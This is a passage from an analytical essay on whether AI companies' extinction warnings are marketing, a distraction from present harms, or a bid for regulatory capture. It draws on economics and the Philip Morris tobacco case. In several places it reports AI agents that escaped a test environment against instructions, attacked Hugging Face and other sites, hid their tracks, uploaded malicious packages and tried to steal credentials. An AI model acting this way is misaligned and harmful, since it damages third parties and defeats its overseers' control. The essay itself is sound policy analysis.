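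The second step concerns how people interpret the warnings. Calo thinks that anyone who has not yet brought AI into a business, agency or classroom will mostly hear that they are about to be left behind. Politicians may conclude that the United States must not let China get there first. Both reactions are plausible, but Calo gives no data on either.

The writer Cal Newport had argued against AI hype and so was well placed to notice a sales pitch, but he took the warnings from Anthropic's staff as a threat. The extinction estimate that Hinton called "not unreasonable" on *Newsnight* came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport concluded that Anthropic's staff were "building what they believe to be a weapon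 of mass destruction" and probably could not prevent an accident with it.

One writer's reaction is weak evidence about investors in general. Researchers could test this step directly by showing investors two descriptions of the same model, one with an extinction warning, and asking what they would pay for a share of the company. They could run the same test with customers and engineers. If the warning raised nobody's opinion of the model, the mechanism would fail at this step.

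The third step seemed easier to defend in 2023, when Calo wrote about "far-off threats", but the recent warnings include dates. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marks spoke of the next few years.

But a danger can be near and still barely reduce sales. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer, but a business that cancels its AI subscription hardly lowers its risk of extinction, because other customers keep paying and the catastrophe would kill everyone. An investor who pulled out would likewise give up the profits and still share the danger. So an extinction warning gives buyers almost no selfish reason to stop buying, even if they believe it, and would hurt sales much less than a warning that the product leaks their data.

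Telling customers that AI could cause extinction therefore does a company little harm. Telling governments may do more, because they can restrict the technology for everyone. The regulatory capture objection concerns whether such rules would hurt the companies or benefit them.

### Advertising by people who mean it

Critics who accuse the developers of marketing do not always accuse them of lying. Phillips quotes a post in which the British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game", but in his Jacobin article Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

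He thinks their belief gives them a reason to keep building. "The risk is the justification," he writes, because people who consider themselves conscientious can argue that someone worse will build the technology if they do not. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, AI therefore appears both as a threat to humanity's existence and as something to develop as fast as possible.

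Philip Ball writes in Prospect that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that the companies themselves now seem to believe it. On this view, AI is dangerous because their special genius made it. Ball thinks those who celebrate AI and those who fear it differ less than one might expect, since both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". He still counts energy use, lost jobs, disinformation and even help with bioweapons among AI's real risks.

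The strongest form of the objection holds even if every speaker is honest, because a belief can spread through an industry when it is useful there. A company that thinks it is handling the most important technology in history may find it easier to recruit ambitious people and raise money. Many people in the industry would then sincerely believe in the danger, whether or not it was real. Coxon's insistence that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" answers the charge of fraud, but it doesn't answer this objection.

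But a useful belief can still be true. Doctors, for example, profit from the true belief that untreated infections kill people. The objection can lower our confidence in the warnings only if the developers would have been fairly likely to believe AI was dangerous even if it weren't. Showing that requires an argument about the evidence they have and how they interpret it.

Seymour describes a large language model as a fixed function that runs each time someone uses it, with no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may talk of its "goals" because this helps them predict its output. In his view, the argument that AI threatens human extinction mistakes this way of speaking for a real cause inside the machine, one that can generate further goals such as avoiding shutdown. He thinks the criti-hype exploits this confusion.

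He is right that people slide from saying "the model behaves as if it wanted this" to saying "the model wants this". But danger may depend only on the behaviour. A chess program can beat people whether or not it wants to win. If a model connected to the right tools kept producing the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, someone would have to stop it, whether or not it really wanted to copy itself.

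The July attack on Hugging Face is the obvious case on which to test this objection. Seymour, as Internazionale summarises him, says that people had connected OpenAI's models to tools for acting in the digital world and relaxed the safety restrictions to test their abilities. On this account, the models did what they had been set up to do and did not rebel. Phillips describes the same agents as breaking out of their test environment, despite explicit instructions not to use the web, and trying to hide their tracks.

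The two accounts are partly compatible, because people can set up a system so that an attack is possible and also tell it not to attack. But if Phillips is right about the instructions, Seymour's account leaves out the worrying part, which is that the agents went on the web despite being told not to. This is alarming even if the agents have no will of their own.

The attack also shows that loss of control is not merely a wishful worry, since part of it has already happened. Seymour and Ball can still reasonably doubt that it would lead to human extinction.

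### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics add that the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. That could happen even if the warnings are true and sincere, and it doesn't follow from their being advertisements.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) says that her claim does not depend on what the executives believe. She finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers.

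Calo explains why a company would prefer the distant danger. To reduce bias, surveillance or job losses, it would have to commit staff and money, which shareholders dislike. To "mitigate the risk of extinction", he expects, it could get by with vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer scientists. Calo accepts in theory the reply that society can attend to both kinds of harm, but says that money and attention are limited in practice, and notes that the extinction statement itself uses the word "priority".

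#### What happened in Europe

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the distraction worked on European politicians. Official documents on AI, such as a 2016 American one and a 2021 European Commission one, did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In spring 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information.

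By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the words of the extinction statement. Seconds afterwards she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down much of the Act. He sees a precedent in 2013, when he says Elon Musk hyped the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

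The sequence of events fits his account, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and would have changed what politicians said about AI in any case. Companies also lobby against costly rules when nobody is talking about extinction.

The Act gives mixed evidence. Its first draft only required companies to notify people about emotion recognition. Campaigners then persuaded legislators to go further, and the final version, as Sharma notes, banned the technology in workplaces and education, with exemptions for fighting crime. Campaigners against a present harm therefore won a substantial ban while speeches in Europe were beginning to mention extinction. They might have won more if extinction had not competed for attention, but we can't determine that from one law.

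#### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the distraction affects ordinary readers. They ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance so that they could not choose them to suit the data.

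Participants saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. If the distraction claim were true of individual readers, that concern should have fallen. Across the experiments, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

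This is good evidence against the idea that one fear pushes out another in a reader's mind. But a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, while parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. An official who would have worked on discrimination could be moved to a new office for catastrophic risk even if nobody had lost interest in discrimination. A few headlines in a survey also cannot reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage.

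#### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim more broadly. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not all neutral in this dispute. They found the claim mostly in opinion pieces and interviews, and reconstructed it as a formal argument. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects, and if it has them, it distracts from real harms. They doubt all four:

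| Supposed effect of extinction talk | Their reply |
| --- | --- |
| It increases hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| It lets executives dominate the debate and ask for self-regulation | Executives already had power and resources, and many people without their interests signed the extinction statement |
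| It lets companies steer discussion towards the future | Google publicly took its Gemini image generator offline because of present faults, and OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks |
| It leads politicians to legislate for future AI | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks |

They also argue that these effects don't necessarily cause distraction, since concern about one risk can increase concern about another. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it continued to get funding. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about extinction might consider it ineffective to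 spend money on cleaning a model's training data, as someone concerned about bias would.

Their replies do more to show that the critics have not proved their case than to rule out distraction. Newsom's veto shows that one catastrophic-risk bill failed, but not how much of the legislature's time the bill took up. Organisations that kept their funding might have received more without the extinction warnings. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers complain about this competition for the attention of regulators, academics and funders, and that researchers on the other side sometimes dispute whether the imbalance exists.

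So far, the claim that extinction talk makes people forget present harms looks false, but whether it takes time and money away from addressing them is an open question. Settling it would require tracking budgets, grants and committee hours before and after 2023, and comparing places where politicians took up the extinction theme with places where they did not. Surveys of the public and lists of examples cannot replace that evidence.

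### What would count against the objection

Almost anything a company says can be called marketing. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. That is close to the distraction argument, and it came from a company that sells AI. A cynic who says Anthropic's warnings are meant to impress customers and regulators could also say Meta's reassurances were meant to soothe them. But if warnings and reassurances are both marketing, calling them that doesn't help us decide which to believe.

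Probability theory sets a limit here. In the earlier example of warnings that pay, a warning raised the reader's estimate of the danger from 10 to about 13 per cent. The developer in that example stays silent with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not, so silence must lower the estimate:

odds without a warning = 1/9 × 0.3/0.5 = 1/15, or about 6 per cent

The two results must average to the original 10 per cent, weighted by how often each occurs. If a reader decides that a warning isn't evidence either way, he has to treat its absence the same way. If he lowers his estimate when a company warns ("they're hyping it"), then to be consistent he has to raise it when the company keeps quiet.

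A more specific version of the objection does rule things out. If danger sells because it implies power, and only as long as it doesn't frighten buyers away, then companies should talk freely about grand future dangers and say little about present failures that make them look careless or invite lawsuits. Several kinds of observation would count against this:

- Companies volunteer damaging details about their own accidents.
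- People with nothing to sell find the same dangers independently.
- Investors and customers think less of a product after hearing the warning.

Events in 2026 partly tested the objection. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, recounts that OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face and brought in independent researchers. Their 91-page report revealed that some 1,200 agents had taken part and that the attack was much worse than people had thought. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies. These disclosures are some evidence against the objection, because the failures were recent and embarrassing. However, OpenAI may have had little choice about reporting the attack once its agents had broken into another company.

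OpenAI was less open about other incidents. After Reuters reported an attack on a German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. It had not officially confirmed several other attacks alleged by independent researchers. The researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository programmers use to share code, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that incident but called the agents' actions "benign".

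If every sign of danger were good publicity, the company would have had no reason to play this one down. The crude version of the objection therefore explains this case poorly. The more specific version explains it better, since it predicts reticence about present failures. But a company that sincerely feared AI would also want to avoid lawsuits and angry customers, so we can't tell from its reticence whether its larger warnings are sincere.

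The researchers' findings are more useful. A marketing motive cannot explain why outsiders found malicious packages that OpenAI had not announced. Phillips makes a related point in Jacobin about the boy who cried wolf. The boy's false alarms made people ignore him, but a wolf did come in the end, and the villagers would have learned more by looking for it than by discussing the boy. The packages are evidence that agents can do harm without permission, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which nobody can check by looking.

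David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the extinction warnings a corporate stunt, because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he accepted that executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. The age of the concerns counts against the claim that the companies invented them to sell AI, but it doesn't answer Seymour, who knows that the fears are old and asks what they do for the industry now.

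The strongest evidence against Seymour's version would be a developer giving up revenue because of what it believed, for instance by withdrawing a profitable model over a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed. If developers never did this when their own tests gave them reason to, the objection would be stronger, though their warnings might still be true.

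## The regulatory capture objection and the companies' lobbying record

Critics who suspect regulatory capture think the leading AI developers issue warnings to get rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Alexander calls this the most popular of the cynical explanations, although he rejects it. Regulation usually costs a company money, so a developer that frightens legislators seems to be acting against its own interests, and the developers' defenders mention this loss more often than any other. If the critics are right, the leading developers would gain from the regulation.

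### Why a company might want to be regulated

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit rather than the public's. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Readers now associate the article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase does not appear in it.

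Stigler listed four things an industry can get from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, benefited from limits on imported oil that cost the public at least $5 billion a year. Stigler thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but they would have had to share it with anyone who opened a refinery.

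Regulators can be very good at keeping competitors out. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The closest equivalent for AI would be a licence requirement for training powerful models. An agency that issued few licences would protect the companies that already had one.

But Stigler also explained why the largest companies might not get the rules they want. Small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, and legislators often favour them. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Official procedures also cause expensive delays and let outsiders influence the industry's business.

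Later economists have softened his thesis. A critic in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close.

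*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how such rules win public support. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and therefore benefit from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same laws because they disapprove of drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them.

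In Yandle's story, the Baptists could be right that alcohol is harmful even though the bootleggers profit from their campaign. An AI executive could play both parts, sincerely fearing the technology and expecting to profit from the rules.

### How a rule can hurt competitors more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company would gain from a rule that makes business more expensive. A company that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money until they give up, whereas raising their costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business. The paper gives the example of a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant company almost nothing.

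Their model has one dominant company and many small competitors. When a rule makes each unit more expensive for the small companies to produce, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant company can then sell the same quantity at the higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − s) × η))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the small companies to make one more unit, and *s* is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities ε and η measure how strongly price affects how much customers buy and how much the small companies produce, respectively.

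Suppose the dominant company has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. If a rule adds $10 to the small companies' cost per unit, the price rises by about $4.44. The dominant company gains as long as the rule adds less than $4.44 to its own average cost. If customers are less willing to go without the product, and ε is only 0.2, the price rises by $8 and the strategy is much more profitable.

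The formula applies to costs that grow with output. Much of the cost of complying with AI rules, such as the salaries of a legal team, would probably be fixed regardless of how many customers the company served. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost reduces competition mainly by driving small companies out of the market or discouraging new ones from entering.

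### A compliance cost of $10 million

Suppose a rule costs every AI company $10 million a year, whatever its size:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $100 million | 10% | None |

Without an exemption, the burden on the smallest company is 500 times as heavy as on the largest. A company with $100 million in revenue and $15 million in profit would lose two-thirds of that profit. If it closed and the largest company took over half its sales, earning 40 cents on each extra dollar, the largest company would gain $20 million a year, twice the $10 million the rule cost it.

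The exemption removes this advantage, because the small company now pays nothing and the largest still pays $10 million. A company with revenue just below $500 million might hesitate to grow, because crossing that threshold would cost it 2 per cent of its revenue. But that is a much smaller problem for competition than a cost of 10 per cent for every company with revenue of $100 million.

How real compliance costs vary with company size therefore matters. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports Alexander's estimate that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If the increase is 2 per cent for every company, large companies gain no advantage of the kind shown in the table. Strange Loop Canon objects that the estimate leaves out the "coordination friction" that evaluators cause when other staff must work around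 them. That friction might slow down large companies as well as small ones, so a higher total cost would not by itself prove that a rule favours the largest companies.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the capture argument with a similar qualification in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* They say that licensing, computing-power thresholds and expensive compliance procedures may favour established laboratories over small developers and open-source projects, depending on how legislators design them.

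### How Philip Morris came to support tobacco regulation

Philip Morris USA, the largest US cigarette maker, is a well-documented case of a company that asked for regulation. It supported the June 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Its parent company, Altria, had by then supported FDA regulation for more than eight years, according to Convenience Store News' *Senate Passes Bill for FDA to Regulate Tobacco*.

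Philip Morris had earlier been among the companies that sued the FDA when the agency first tried to regulate cigarettes. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports what Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found in the company's internal documents about its change of position. From 2000 the company worked closely with legislators and ran a large publicity campaign for regulation. It wanted to look responsible, distinguish itself from other cigarette makers and divide the health groups that opposed it.

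The company's lawyers had begun to see advantages even earlier. In a 1998 document discussed by Anne Landman, Philip Morris lawyer Mark Berlind recommended that the company campaign for regulation to preserve the principle that adults may choose to take the inherent risks of smoking. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) suggests that the company also hoped to shift legal responsibility for those risks to the government.

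The 2009 law was a compromise between Philip Morris and organisations that campaigned against smoking. Glantz and his colleagues list provisions that helped each side:

| Subject | What campaigners gained | What limited the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes | The FDA could order companies to reduce or remove harmful ingredients | It could not ban all cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero |
| New products | Companies needed approval before selling them | Products on sale by 15 February 2007 did not need it |
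| Flavours | The law banned many, including strawberry and chocolate | It left out menthol |
| State and local law | States could restrict tobacco advertising | They could not set their own product standards |
| Scientific advice | A committee would review proposed rules | Three of its members, without votes, would represent tobacco interests |

The law's treatment of new products was especially useful to the market leader, Philip Morris USA, which had half of American cigarette sales according to Altria's *2009 Annual Report* (2010). Competitors now needed the FDA's permission to sell a new cigarette, while established brands stayed on the market. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the second- and third-largest companies, opposed the law. Philip Morris's main rivals argued that it would lock in the company's market share, according to MPR News' *Senate votes to allow FDA to regulate tobacco* (2009).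 Glantz and his colleagues partly agreed, writing that even a perfect law would help the company by preserving the status quo.

The bill's supporters matched Yandle's coalition almost literally. A speaker in the House of Representatives, whose remarks appear in the Congressional Record (2009), said that more than 1,000 health and faith-based groups supported the bill. The campaigner Matthew Myers called it the strongest anti-tobacco measure Congress had ever passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA set to get tobacco powers*. He may have been right even though the bill suited Philip Morris, because a law can both reduce smoking and protect the largest seller.

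The Philip Morris case shows that a company may ask for regulation out of self-interest, and that its support is weak evidence of whether a law is good. It also shows why a charge of capture isn't enough to dismiss a danger. Philip Morris had its own interests in mind, but smoking really was killing people, 400,000 a year according to a supporter of the law in PBS's *Senate votes to give regulators new powers over tobacco*.

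The comparison with AI is also limited because Philip Morris did not need to frighten anyone. Scientists had established the danger of smoking decades earlier, and the company had spent years resisting their conclusions. Its lobbying is therefore a precedent for seeking favourable rules once the public is already alarmed, but not for inventing a danger to get them.

### The charge against AI developers

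Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers were AI executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. Like Peltzman, he cited Dodd-Frank, and said the big banks it was supposed to restrain had grown even larger.

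Andreessen has a financial interest of his own, since his firm would lose money if regulation hurt the start-ups it invests in. This doesn't refute him, but it gives him reason to exaggerate how many rules would hurt small companies, as well as to notice the ones that would.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

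In September 2026, Sacks replied to Amodei that the developers needed no regulatory framework to control the pace of development. That would be a good reply if they could slow down together without help, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may be illegal, and a law could remove that obstacle. So a developer who sincerely feared a race would want a law, as would one who hoped to use it against competitors.

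Responding to Amodei's September proposal, former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger accepts that AI could be dangerous and that placing independent evaluators inside every leading laboratory might be a good idea. He objects that giant companies already have the lawyers and compliance staff for such a rule, while start-ups do not. He doubts that Altman and Musk would have agreed so quickly unless the deal was good for all three men.

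The cost of evaluators is probably a weak point in Kinzinger's argument. Under a rule for leading laboratories, a start-up that builds an application on somebody else's model would not need evaluators. A newcomer training its own leading model would need them, but it would already be spending enormous sums on computers and researchers. Ten evaluators costing $500,000 each would add $5 million a year, or half a per cent of a $1 billion budget.

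Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of progress could affect competition much more, depending on their form. If every company could improve its models only at a certain rate, a company six months ahead would stay ahead. If the law instead capped how capable any model could be, the leader would have to stop at the cap while its competitors caught up.

The quick agreement between Altman, Musk and Amodei makes it less likely that they were plotting against one another. Philip Morris's main competitors fought the tobacco law because they expected it to help Philip Morris at their expense. If Altman and Musk thought that Amodei's plan would do the same for Anthropic, they would have had reason to resist it. But all three could still benefit at the expense of companies that were not consulted.

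### What "capture" can mean

People use the word "capture" for at least three kinds of behaviour. A company may ask for regulation, try to weaken it, or push for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Only the last fits Andreessen's charge. Weakening a rule may harm the public, but it often saves the company's competitors money too.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, is based on interviews with 17 AI policy specialists about industry influence in the United States. The specialists mainly feared that the industry would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

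In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a means of influence, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. Agenda-setting is the most relevant to warnings, since a company that talks about extinction may affect what legislators discuss even if it never proposes a law. But the study recorded what a small group of experts believed before the major state laws and election spending of 2025 and 2026, and it did not measure how much the companies' efforts changed policy.

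### OpenAI

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a company's licence for breaking the agency's safety standards. Stigler would have expected an established company to want this kind of barrier. Altman also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects, and later that month OpenAI proposed that models below a high threshold should not need a licence.

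Such an exemption protects companies that stay small, but not one that wants to challenge OpenAI with an equally powerful model. That company would need a licence, and OpenAI would probably have one first. So the capture objection has some force here. But Congress did not create the agency, and nobody knows how strict or expensive it would have been.

OpenAI was also trying to soften rules in Europe. In 2022, it told European officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes, according to documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission and reported on in June 2023. OpenAI did not want the AI Act to automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have subjected them to stricter requirements. The version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not classify them that way.

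This was an attempt to weaken a rule, which would have helped every company that made general-purpose models, including OpenAI's competitors. It also does not directly contradict Altman's warnings, because the high-risk category covered uses such as hiring and education rather than a loss of human control.

OpenAI's opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047 is harder to explain if its warnings are sincere. The 2024 bill aimed to prevent catastrophic harm, including mass casualties, by requiring developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

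In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. Laws that stop states from making their own rules are also a key strategy of the tobacco industry, according to Glantz and his colleagues. A company can sincerely want a federal law and oppose a state one, but if the federal government blocks state laws and passes nothing demanding itself, the companies end up with less regulation.

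Early on, therefore, OpenAI asked for rules that might have protected it and tried several times to avoid rules that would have cost it money. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times in July 2026 that OpenAI wanted its warnings to show that it deserved large investments and "privileged regulatory status". Protection from state laws would be a privilege in that sense, but smaller companies would share it, so it would not give OpenAI a lasting advantage over them.

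### Anthropic

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. It first said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Its requested changes included limiting the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

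Anthropic weakened a bill and then cautiously supported it. The bill would have applied mainly to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, and Anthropic was one of the few that did. Its support is hard to explain as an attempt to crush start-ups, because almost none of them could spend that much.

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which became law later that month. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires reports of serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Among companies that train very large models, those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

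Sacks made his accusation shortly afterwards. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to the $500 million threshold. As in the worked example, this threshold spares a company with revenue of $100 million most of the cost, so the law gives Anthropic almost no advantage over it.

The law could still help Anthropic against competitors of its own size if it raised their costs more than Anthropic's. Anthropic had already published a safety policy, so a legal requirement to publish one cost it little, as in Salop and Scheffman's example of a nearly costless standard. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published policies, so the law did not impose a large new expense on them either.

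Defenders of Sacks could argue that start-ups will suffer if fifty states each pass a slightly different law, and Anthropic did oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. But that position leaves more room for regulation of every company, including Anthropic. Opposing the ban may also improve Anthropic's reputation, and improving its own reputation was one of Philip Morris's aims. A company can want a better reputation without wanting to hurt its competitors.

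### The companies that resisted

Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, although they could have paid for compliance much more easily than any start-up. Their objections are evidence against the claim that the bill favored the largest developers. Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI would probably have had to follow it. Andreessen's firm opposed it and warned of harm to start-ups and open-source developers, which could have suffered indirectly if Meta had become less willing to release its models.

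The same division appeared in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other technology companies published a letter warning legislators not to regulate in a way that would "drive innovation overseas", as the Hindustan Times reported. Nvidia benefits when more AI companies buy its chips, so it has little reason to want barriers to entry. Microsoft and Meta can afford almost any compliance department, but they also preferred lighter rules.

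Election spending follows a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee supports a single national framework and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

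In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was much less than the sum behind Leading the Future, so most of the money in these early commitments came from people and companies who wanted less state regulation. The commitments are evidence that the industry was trying to influence politics, but mainly in the direction that Wei's experts feared.

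Brockman gave his money personally, not as official OpenAI policy. The giving is still relevant to how readers judge warnings from OpenAI's leaders, because one of them was paying to limit state regulation of a technology that the company's chief executive had described as a possible cause of extinction.

### Who would pay, and who wrote the rules

The proposals differ in ways that the general charge of capture hides:

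| Rule | Who would mainly pay | Who would largely escape | Who drafted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing agency, 2023 | Developers above a capability threshold | Developers below it | Altman outlined it but no law followed |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Some open-source developers | EU institutions, with industry lobbying |
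| SB 1047 | Developers spending over $100 million on a model | Nearly all start-ups | State senator Scott Wiener, with advocacy groups; Anthropic won amendments |
| SB 53 | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Smaller developers | Wiener, drawing on a report by experts |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Leading developers | Depends on the definition of "leading" | Amodei |

The licensing agency and Amodei's plan are the most open to suspicion of capture, partly because developers proposed them and many details are missing. The Hindustan Times notes that there is no agreed definition of a frontier model. As computers become cheaper, a definition based on today's computing power might eventually include small companies. Legislators could prevent this by adding a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53.

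Companies can also gain influence after a law has passed. Kinzinger fears that only AI's makers will understand it well enough to write the rules. In July 2026, Hassabis called for a watchdog to test the most powerful models, and expected the industry to help. If developers supplied many of the watchdog's experts and computers, it might struggle to contradict them. That could happen even if the original law put the whole cost on the largest companies.

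For the California bills, the evidence is fairly strong that the leading developers wanted to influence the rules and often to weaken them. The evidence that they wanted rules to crush smaller competitors is much weaker, since the bills exempted most of those competitors and the largest companies often opposed the bills.

### Whether extinction warnings are a sensible way to seek protection

A company that asks for a favourable rule cannot be sure of getting it, and a warning of extinction makes a harsh rule more likely too. As a strategy, the warning would pay only if

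*p* × G > *q* × L,

where *p* is how much the warning raises the chance of a favourable rule, G is the gain from that rule, *q* is how much the warning raises the chance of a harmful one, and L is the loss.

Suppose a licence system would earn a developer an extra $2 billion and a long ban on new models would cost it $20 billion. For the developer to expect a profit from its warning, the warning would have to raise the chance of the licence system by more than ten times as much as it raised the chance of the ban. These figures are invented, but the loss from a ban could easily exceed the gain from a licence system that excludes a few start-ups, because a leading developer competes mostly with other large companies.

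AI companies could realistically face harsh rules. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, American lawmakers moved to require a "kill switch" that would let the government turn off AI tools that behaved unexpectedly. Few businesses would choose to give the government that power over their main product.

Philip Morris protected itself against this kind of outcome by supporting a law that explicitly prevented the FDA from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine. A developer that mainly wanted protection from competitors would probably seek a similar guarantee before warning of catastrophe. It could also argue for licences on the grounds of fraud or data security, which might justify a barrier to new companies without leading anyone to ask why existing ones should be allowed to continue.

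## The view that motives do not settle whether the warnings are true

A company could warn of catastrophe purely to raise money, and AI could still be dangerous. Some writers therefore conclude that arguments about sincerity, marketing and regulatory capture cannot establish whether the danger is real, because they concern the companies rather than the technology.

### Ignoring the motive, or accepting it

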